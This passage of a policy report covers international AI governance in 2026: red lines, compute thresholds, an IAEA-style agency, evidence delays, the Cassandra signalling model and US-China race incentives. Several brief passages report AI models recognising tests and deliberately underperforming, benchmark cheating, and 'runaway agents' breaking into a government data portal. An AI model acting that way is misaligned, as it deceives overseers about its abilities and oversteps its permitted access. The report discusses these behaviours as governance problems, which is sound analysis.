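| States endorse first red lines at the summit in India in February | The campaign held a workshop in Delhi, but its own account lists no endorsement by states |
| The UN Panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | The Panel published briefs on loss of control and capacity-building |
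| The Global Dialogue produces a document with red lines in July | The co-chairs' four points of convergence contained none |
| A General Assembly resolution invites negotiations, or a group of willing states launches them | 32 states signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks UN members to explore creating an institution but opens no treaty talks |

With less than a month left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. The campaign can still point to some progress. It has spoken with diplomats from more than 20 countries, and it reports that the same six subjects came up at every workshop, including chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and the safety of children. But governments can agree that a subject matters long before they agree on specific limits. They have discussed autonomous weapons, another of the six, for more than a decade. In November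 they gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

More influential people have also backed the idea. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification of AI safety, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports. Later that month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Security Council that countries should ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and agree on common standards for testing models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

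Companies have set some thresholds for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to halt development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. This trigger has an indicator, a threshold and an action, but the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and checks its own compliance.

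*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, proposes merging the companies' thresholds into one set that all of them already accept, and creating a public website showing how close AI systems are to each threshold. This work could start without a treaty. The merged set would probably be weak, because it could include only what the least cautious company had accepted, but it would at least give governments a written minimum to build on.

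### A convention, an observatory and an agency

The experts who advised the Council of Presidents thought that AGI might well arrive within the decade. They made four proposals that could together provide most of what is needed to trigger action. An observatory would track progress towards AGI and warn governments early. A certification system would verify that systems are secure, under control and not deceptive. A framework convention would define tiers of risk and, as quoted by dw2, "red lines or tripwires". The fourth proposal, a study of whether to create a UN agency, might lead to a body that could declare that a red line had been crossed.

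The proposals contain no numbers. Glenn's May 2026 slides for the Council come closer to a specific trigger, with a rule he attributes to the head of Microsoft's AI business. Under this rule, people should shut down an AI system when it can improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Because the rule requires all four conditions, it would apply only when the system was already very hard to stop. Glenn also warns in the slides that people might be unable to turn off AI that improves itself. A useful trigger would have to come well before a system met the fourth condition, perhaps when it met any two.

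A framework convention is a treaty that sets out goals and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols, as the UN's climate convention does. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed one for AI, the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, with nine possible protocols. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop AI above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would ban all development above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

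This approach lets states join before they agree on the hard parts, but they may never get to those parts. José Jaime Villalobos, who was also on the Council's expert panel, and Matthijs Maas recommend naming the protocols at the start and setting dates for negotiating them. For a trigger, states could do the equivalent by signing the convention with a provisional threshold that applies until the parties agree on a better one.

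Many proposals would model an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's statute dates from 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened its role. Its inspectors count nuclear material and check that countries have not diverted it to weapons. Their threshold is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. If the IAEA's 35-country board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security Council.

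The IAEA therefore has an indicator, a threshold, inspectors and a board that can declare a breach, but it depends on others for most of the action. Its board found Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions 15 months later. An AI agency would face a harder version of this problem. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, which do not include the Council's five permanent members, because the treaty recognises them as nuclear powers. An AI agency would mostly have to inspect companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto the Council's response.

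Robert Trager and others propose an organisation that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting international standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and could do so without a vote in the Security Council. The Montreal Protocol likewise restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries outside the treaty. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by scientists who took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also proposed that access to global markets depend on rules approved by an international audit. Trade restrictions work only if the certified countries include enough large markets.

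The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which researchers circulated again in November 2026, starts from institutions instead of thresholds. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, which favours a system centred on the UN. It reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, doubling about every 14 months.

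A trigger based on incident counts would respond to real harm, but the number of recorded incidents also rises when more people use AI and when journalists pay more attention to it. A country that encouraged reporting would reach a threshold sooner than one that discouraged it. Because it would count only confirmed harm, the trigger would also miss some of the most important warnings. If thieves copied the files that make up a dangerous model, the count might not change until they used it.

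### Thresholds that age and tests that people can cheat

A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 4.4 × 10^23 in three years, less than a twentieth as much. It would then fall below a threshold still set at 10^25 FLOP.

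Most proposals would revise the threshold regularly. Miotti and Wasil want countries to meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. If efficiency kept improving at the past rate, an unrevised threshold would be too high by a factor of 2.8 after a year, but by only about 19% after two months. Diplomats cannot renegotiate a treaty every two months, so a technical body would have to set the number. Ozone-style adjustments are a possible compromise. Governments would keep control of the required action and let experts change the threshold within agreed limits.

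Lowering the threshold might leave auditors less time for dangerous models. As chips become cheaper, more companies and universities will be able to afford 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so auditors would have to examine many more models, most of them harmless.

Developers could also cheat by dividing a large training run among several data centres, or by improving a model after its main training in ways that the threshold doesn't count. Experts disagree about whether computing power used after the main training, or to run the finished model, should count. Developers could also evade a threshold based on test results. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently during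 it even if its developer is honest.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing its cars on the road. The closest equivalent for AI is to let auditors look inside a model and monitor how people use it after release. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes use other measures alongside computing power, which would make cheating harder because a developer would have to cheat on several measures at once. Using several measures would also make disputes more likely, because their results may conflict.

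Computing power has the advantage that outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Authorities could follow chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres from satellites, require cloud companies to identify large customers, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible of these methods, and monitoring devices built into the chips the least feasible. All these methods would become less effective if developers could train dangerous models on widely available hardware.

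### Who could declare a threshold crossed

Even a good indicator may not show clearly whether AI has crossed a threshold. If governments had agreed to act at a time horizon of 40 hours, they would have been arguing in June 2026 about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it. METR's results put the model below the threshold if runs with cheating counted as failures and above it if those runs were left out. The asteroid rules avoid this kind of argument by specifying what to do when a measurement is missing. An AI trigger would need a similar rule for cheating, and someone with the authority to apply it.

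Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would make this judgement. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so others would have to accept its results. American and Chinese officials would then each decide whether their own countries' companies had to pause. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could reduce suspicion, although each country would still be responsible for enforcing a pause. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States at the Security Council in September, opposed any global regulatory body.

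Governments could start with a trigger that obliges them only to meet. The institution that 32 states want to explore would convene countries when AI crossed certain thresholds. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Guterres set a one-year deadline for a risk framework, which could include the same duty to meet. For example, states might agree to meet within 30 days if institutes in two countries reported that a model had passed a stated test. No institute would have to order a pause, and a false alarm would take up little more than a few days of diplomats' time.

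## Why the evidence comes late and leaves room for doubt

A trigger is useful only if the measurement behind it arrives in time and officials believe it. Both conditions are hard to meet in AI governance because assessments take months while the technology keeps changing, the tests have known flaws, and governments have reasons to discount what experts tell them.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to find out how those capabilities affect society. A government that acts before researchers know the effects may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the danger of waiting, though it calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

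The dilemma is hardest for risks from future capabilities, where governments most need projections but know least. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is now robust evidence about AI-generated media and cybersecurity, where harm has already occurred. For future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Suppose experts take 12 months to assess a model's abilities and governments take another 12 to negotiate a response. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, it grows about 11-fold (2^(24/7)) before the response begins. At the Panel's more recent doubling time of 4.6 months, it grows about 37-fold. Neither assessment body published these figures, which are simple arithmetic and assume that the trend continues.

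| Time from first evidence to agreed response | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (experts and negotiators work at the same time) | 3-fold | 6-fold |
| 18 months (experts need only 6 months) | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| 24 months (12 for each, one after the other) | 11-fold | 37-fold |

An agent that could complete 16-hour tasks at the start would complete tasks of about 170 or 600 hours after 24 months, or roughly one or four months of full-time work. The time horizon doesn't measure harm, so the agent would not be 11 or 37 times as dangerous, but negotiators would be agreeing on rules for a system very different from the one the experts had studied. Starting the negotiations before the assessment is finished would help more than halving the time the experts take.

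### Flaws in the tests

Some tests have become too easy. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On a 200-question test, a model that scores 95% gets ten wrong, and luck alone could move its score by three points. Researchers are replacing question sets with simulated environments in which an agent has to act, but these cost more to build and few organisations have paid for them.

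Models may also have memorised the answers to a test if it was on the internet when developers collected their training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a type of problem, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions on the test. It will score 25% plus 60% of the remaining 75%, which is 70%. Testers increasingly keep their questions private to prevent this, so outsiders have to trust their account of what the questions were.

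A third flaw can make a model look safer than it is. The Panel points out that a model could recognise a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly on it, either because someone instructed it to or on its own. This flaw and memorised answers mostly affect different tests, so their effects don't cancel out. A government could easily overestimate how useful a model is and underestimate how dangerous it is.

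Developers control much of the remaining evidence. According to the Panel, they design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. If a company runs 20 tests for dangerous abilities and publishes only the 18 with reassuring results, it misleads readers even though everything it publishes is true. Companies also have unreleased models. If the best of these is six months ahead of the public ones, its time horizon could be 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as theirs, based on the two doubling times above.

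The Panel also warns about "AI washing", or misleading claims about what AI can do, especially when companies attribute layoffs to AI. Companies therefore tell ministers too little about some abilities and exaggerate others.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep incident databases. But companies still have no common standard for sharing data on how people use their models without revealing private information.

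The evidence covers a small part of the world's work and languages. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. Economic studies concentrate on rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the Panel cautions that policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. Safety results in English may not hold in other languages. Performance can also depend on where a system was built. In one comparison, an assistant in a national health app was 93% accurate at sorting patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign system.

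How much these flaws matter to a projection depends on whether they change over time. A constant error casts doubt on the projected date but gives little reason to doubt the direction of the trend. If tests overstated every model's time horizon by a factor of four, for example, the doubling time would be unaffected, and AI would reach any given level two doublings later than projected, which is 14 months at the slower rate and about nine at the faster one. A flaw that grows with each generation of models, as their ability to recognise tests seems to, would also distort the estimated doubling time.

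### A range too wide to act on

The OECD's scenarios range from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. They faithfully summarize what experts think but give a minister little to act on, because a large new regulator would look wasteful if AI progress plateaued and far too small if AI surpassed people at most cognitive work.

Better risk analysis could narrow the choice, but the methods are immature. According to Jackson and colleagues, most work on catastrophic AI risk has no systematic way to assign probabilities to the scenarios it describes, so it is hard to use for setting priorities or comparing policies. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and experts haven't agreed on a definition.

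One reply is that a government can test each policy against every scenario and choose one that never turns out very badly, even if it doesn't know which scenario will happen. The table applies this to the OECD's four scenarios. The costs, in millions of euros, are invented and include both the policy and the damage it fails to prevent. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the best policy for that scenario.

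| Policy | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 300 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Fund a team for testing and incidents | 20 | 40 | 120 | 520 | 120 |
| License every large model | 200 | 205 | 240 | 400 | 200 |

The testing team has the smallest maximum regret, even if a sceptic removes *Progress Accelerates* from the table, and officials can reach this result without agreeing on probabilities. But the method depends heavily on the most extreme case. If relying on the testing team under *Progress Accelerates* cost 620 million instead of 520 million, the team's maximum regret would be 220 million and licensing would have the smallest. Officials who disagree about probabilities may argue instead about which scenarios to include and how bad to make them.

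The method works best for modest preparations that are useful in most futures, such as training people to test AI systems. It can't settle whether to pause frontier AI, because a pause would cause large losses in some scenarios and might prevent a disaster in others.

### Why a truthful warning may not be believed

Even accurate evidence may have no effect if the people who receive it suspect the messenger's motives. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2021) explains mathematically how people could come to disbelieve an honest expert. The title refers to the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. The paper's main example is climate change, with one expert and N contributors, who could be people or countries. Each contributor benefits from its own emissions, but total emissions harm everyone.

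The game has four steps:

1. Chance sets the severity of the damage, ω, somewhere between a mild value a and a severe value b, with every value equally likely.
2. The expert learns the true severity. The contributors know only the range.
3. The expert sends all the contributors a message about the severity. Sending it costs nothing, and they cannot check whether it is true.
4. The contributors choose their emissions, all at the same time.

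If contributor i emits e_i, its payoff is:

e_i − (ω/β) × (e_1^β + … + e_N^β)

The first term is the benefit, and the second is the damage from everyone's emissions. The number β, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply damage rises with emissions. Contributors care only about their own payoffs, while the expert wants to maximize the total payoff, and everyone knows this.

When β is 2, a contributor who expects a severity of ω emits 1/ω. The expert would prefer that each contributor emit 1/(Nω), because each one's emissions harm all N of them. The expert therefore wants the contributors to act as if the damage were N times as severe as it is.

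Suppose there are ten contributors and severity can be anything from 1 to 9. If the true value is 1, the expert would like them to behave as if it were 10, which is off the scale, so the most useful message for the expert to send is "9". The same is true if the value is 5. The contributors can work this out too, so they learn nothing from hearing "9" and fall back on what they believed before, even when the expert really has found a severity of 9, because the expert has no way to prove it.

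A vaguer message, such as "high" or "low", might seem more believable. For that to work, there must be a dividing line at which the expert is equally happy to send either message. On hearing "high", contributors would expect a severity halfway between the line and b. That has to be at least N times the severity at the line, or an expert just below the line would want to say "high" as well. The line can therefore be no higher than b/(2N − 1). If that is no higher than a, there is no room for a line at all, and communication fails completely. This happens whenever:

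N ≥ ½ × (1 + b/a)

If severity ranges from 1 to 9, five contributors are enough to make communication fail. With 193 governments, it fails unless the worst case is more than 385 times as severe as the mildest. Colo also shows that when β is 2 or less, communication fails with only two contributors, however wide the range.

Colo calls the result a second tragedy of the commons. In the first, contributors emit too much even when they know how severe the problem is. The second is that they don't find out how severe it is, because they distrust a warning from an expert who is concerned for everyone.

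The model isn't about AI, but the situation with frontier AI is similar if developing it benefits one country while all countries share the risk of losing control of it. A government that knows that Yoshua Bengio wants countries to take the risks more seriously may discount his warnings, even if he reports exactly what he has found.

### Which assumptions carry the result

*Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026), a successor paper, finds the same problem with more general costs and benefits. Under mild conditions, communication fails if the harm each contributor expects for itself beforehand is at most N times the mildest possible harm. When every severity is equally likely, this condition gives the formula above. However, Colo and Pommey chose an extreme case to isolate one mechanism, and they acknowledge that others, such as scientists' concern for their reputations, can make warnings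 more credible.

The model's assumption that nobody can check the message is only partly true of AI. An institute with access to an AI system can repeat METR's measurements, and a projection for next year can be checked within a year. But nobody can check a claim about how much damage a loss of control would do unless one happens. The model is therefore better at explaining why governments discount warnings about severity than why they would ignore a trend in capabilities.

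It also assumes a single expert. In related models, several experts who speak at the same time generally reveal the whole truth, while experts who speak in turn reveal only part of it. Even if the Panel and the International AI Safety Report speak at the same time, a suspicious government could reasonably treat them as one expert, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

The number of contributors to the problem matters most. Colo and Pommey suggest that experts may fail to persuade the public but still persuade a small group of decision-makers. Frontier AI is more promising than climate change in this respect because two countries produce most of it. With two contributors, a warning has a chance of working if the damage rises steeply enough and the worst case is more than three times as bad as the mildest.

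Colo and Pommey also conclude that experts are more credible when they admit how uncertain the damage is. If the worst case could be very bad, an expert no longer always wants to claim it, so a warning is informative. Assessment bodies therefore face an awkward choice, because a wide range of possible damage makes a warning believable but also harder to act on.

### How officials receive warnings

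Experiments support the model's emphasis on motives. Colo and Pommey cite work by the political scientist Arthur Lupia, in which people judged a speaker's credibility by whether the speaker seemed to share their interests and know the subject. Party loyalty did not help explain their judgments any further. But most such studies concern the public, who can ignore a warning more easily than the official responsible for responding to it.

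The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied officials at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Officials changed their minds more after good news about a programme than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If they treat AI the same way, a reassuring test result will influence them more than an alarming one, and they will read a range of 5 to 66 hours as "about 12".

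Officials can act on evidence when the step is cheap and clear. In an experiment covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to start sending such letters. The mayors could act alone and see the benefit quickly, which is rarely true of preparing for future AI.

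Richard Clarke, who ran counterterrorism at the White House before the September 2001 attacks, has argued that officials resist warnings when the solution is painful. At a 2017 event covered by MIT News, he gave the example of climate change, since addressing it might require higher taxes or new regulations. He also said many experts become agitated when people ignore them, which presumably makes them easier to dismiss. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* proposes a small group drawn from every US cabinet agency to look for credible warnings that no part of government is handling.

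Such a group would need a way to reject bad warnings as well as find good ones. Case studies of ignored experts tend to focus on those who were right. These studies can show how governments miss a true warning, but not how many false ones an official has to read to find it.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

AI researchers have given officials plenty of reasons to be cautious about their predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the country cut most of its funding for the field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because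 AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train radiologists, though many hospitals now also use AI.

More recent forecasts have often underestimated progress, as those about the Mathematical Olympiad did. In a 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In a 2023 survey, they gave the same odds for 2047. An official could take this change as a sign that AI is arriving sooner, or that the people who build it don't know when it will arrive.

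No study seems to have examined how these mistakes have affected officials' trust in AI forecasts. The nearest good evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. False alarms about AI could do similar harm. But predicting progress later than it arrives also does harm, because it leads officials to believe they have more time than they do.

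### Whether to wait for better evidence

Governments have an unusually good reason to be patient about AI because new evidence arrives so quickly. METR's results ruled out one of the OECD's four scenarios within months, whereas climate scientists may need decades to settle a comparable question. Rules can outlast the reasons for them, and there is little evidence about which AI rules work. Delaying useful AI also does harm. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. Stronger evidence may also make agreement easier. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says he becomes more optimistic about international cooperation as evidence of the risks builds up.

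Some evidence of a risk may arrive only with the harm. For example, there might be no conclusive proof that people could lose control of an AI system until it happens. Nobody can recall an open model after its release. Waiting doesn't by itself produce better evidence, and safety tests have become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. Bengio told the publication Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

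Whether a government should wait for better evidence depends heavily on how much late action can still achieve. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a loss of 20 billion euros, and acting now would prevent it at a cost of 1 billion. A government that waits a year will learn whether the danger is real and will pay the billion only if it is, but can then prevent only part of the loss. Leaving aside risk aversion, waiting is cheaper on average if late action would still prevent more than 11 billion of the 20 billion. That may well be true of lost jobs, since a government can retrain and support people after the losses begin. It is much less likely to be true if thieves have copied a dangerous model.

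The calculation also assumes that governments will learn the truth by waiting a year, but they won't if companies keep the relevant results to themselves. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for measures that produce evidence, such as independent testing and mandatory incident reports. A government that wants to wait before licensing or pausing frontier AI especially needs these measures, because without them it may know little more in a year than it does now.

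## Why the states that could act hold back

Independent testing and mandatory incident reports would mostly affect companies in two countries. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement that every other country joined would cover only 10%. If China also joined, the agreement would cover 25%. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

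A few other countries control essential parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in theory refuse to export these machines to any country that rejected an agreement. But the machines already installed would keep producing chips for some time, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. The decision to slow or control frontier AI still rests mainly with the United States and China.

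### What the United States rejects, and what it accepts

The General Assembly approved the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, citing his links to Russian state institutions. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports.

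The American delegate cited sovereignty and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition". Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The Panel has no power to dictate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about what its work might lead to.

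Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, has opposed global governance of AI all year. In February he told an audience in India that the United States "totally" rejected it, and offered American AI exports as a better way to gain national independence, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In September he told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" and that AI's risks were no reason to pause its development, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He encouraged each country to regulate AI through its own legislature.

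At home, the administration has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary code of conduct, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems that surpass people.) The signatories represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

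1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

This structure is sensible and similar to one banks use. But the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text acknowledges that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but on the same day Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'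 AI development* (2026).

The administration can be much firmer when it wants to be. Tanner and colleagues mention that it delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer, and that American allies then wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. The administration objects more to other people controlling American AI than to government control as such.

### What China supports

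China voted for the Panel's members and asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. It is also open to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But it has also been building its own institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

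Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the needs of the Global South, and that António Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he called for people to keep control of AI and criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security to cover it, presumably a reference to American limits on chip exports.

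WAICO's stated aims are for AI to be beneficial, safe and fair, which any government could endorse. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had by making promises.

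It is hard to tell how far China would go, because it risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is certain to block anything binding. Like the United States, China stayed out of September's call for control of frontier models, according to a headline in UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). Only an American offer to accept inspections would show whether China would accept them too.

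### From a hotline to "joint guardrails"

The US and China have made more progress with each other than at the UN. After Xi visited Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

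A hotline would be useful in a case like OpenAI's runaway agents, which also broke into an Australian government data portal. If agents from an American company entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. The September statements did not define an incident or specify who would answer a call. If the two governments define incidents differently, one may not send a warning that the other expects.

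Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

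On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was still a marked change from before the September summit, when Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and nothing announced since contradicts him.

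### Why both might race when both would rather not

Two governments can prefer mutual restraint and still race, because each fears being the only one to hold back. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
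| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both governments. But a government that restrains while the other races gets 0, when it would have got 2 by racing. If it believes the other will restrain with probability p, it expects 4p from restraining and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

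In general, call mutual restraint R, racing alone T, mutual racing P and restraining alone S. If R is greater than T, and P is greater than S, a government should restrain when:

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

Inspections can lower this threshold. If they revealed cheating early enough for the state that held back to catch up, that state would lose less by restraining alone. Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%.

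Projections of AI progress can raise or lower the threshold. A government that becomes convinced that a race could end in loss of control will value mutual racing less, and lowering P from 2 to 1 reduces the threshold to 50%. But the same projection may also convince the government that whoever leads will gain enormous power, and raising T from 3 to 3.8 alone increases the threshold to 91%. If both changes happen together, the threshold is 83%, which is still higher than before the government saw the projection. Scientists who show governments a steep trend to encourage caution may therefore encourage a race instead.

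If racing alone is worth more than 4, a government does best by racing whatever the other does, and reassurance doesn't change that. Trump's speech to the General Assembly in September suggested he sees the contest roughly this way. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that "whoever wins" superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He had also asked American companies not to slow down, to stay ahead of China, according to Mint. But he agreed to joint guardrails two months after the speech, so his view may be less fixed than it implied. Chan thinks confidence in the American lead makes it easier for Trump to approve talks.

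The table treats each country as one player, but neither is. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. In September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta played down the danger. Trump's commerce secretary favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. If the president listened to different advisers, the American payoffs could change without any new evidence about AI.

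The table also presents the two sides as equal, but a freeze at today's level would preserve an American lead. China would therefore probably value a freeze less than the United States would, and might ask for access to chips in return. That trade would be difficult while the United States is tightening its chip rules.

Real governments also choose more than once. Trump and Xi have met three times this year and plan to meet again in Miami in December, so each can reward or punish what the other did last time. This makes restraint easier to sustain, unless one side believes a single breakthrough could settle the contest before the next meeting. Governments can also take small steps, such as sharing test methods, that would do them little harm if the other side cheated.

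The table omits payoffs for the other 191 members of the UN, although a loss of control would harm them too. Two governments that considered only their own losses would accept more risk than the world as a whole should.

### What the exclusion of military AI hides

The resolution that created the Panel and the Global Dialogue limits both to the "non-military domain". Governments probably accepted this because they wanted to adopt the text without a vote, and states with advanced armed forces could have broken the consensus if the text had opened their programmes to study. Precedent probably mattered too. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, covered only non-military systems, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments that wanted to discuss autonomous weapons already had separate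 talks in Geneva.

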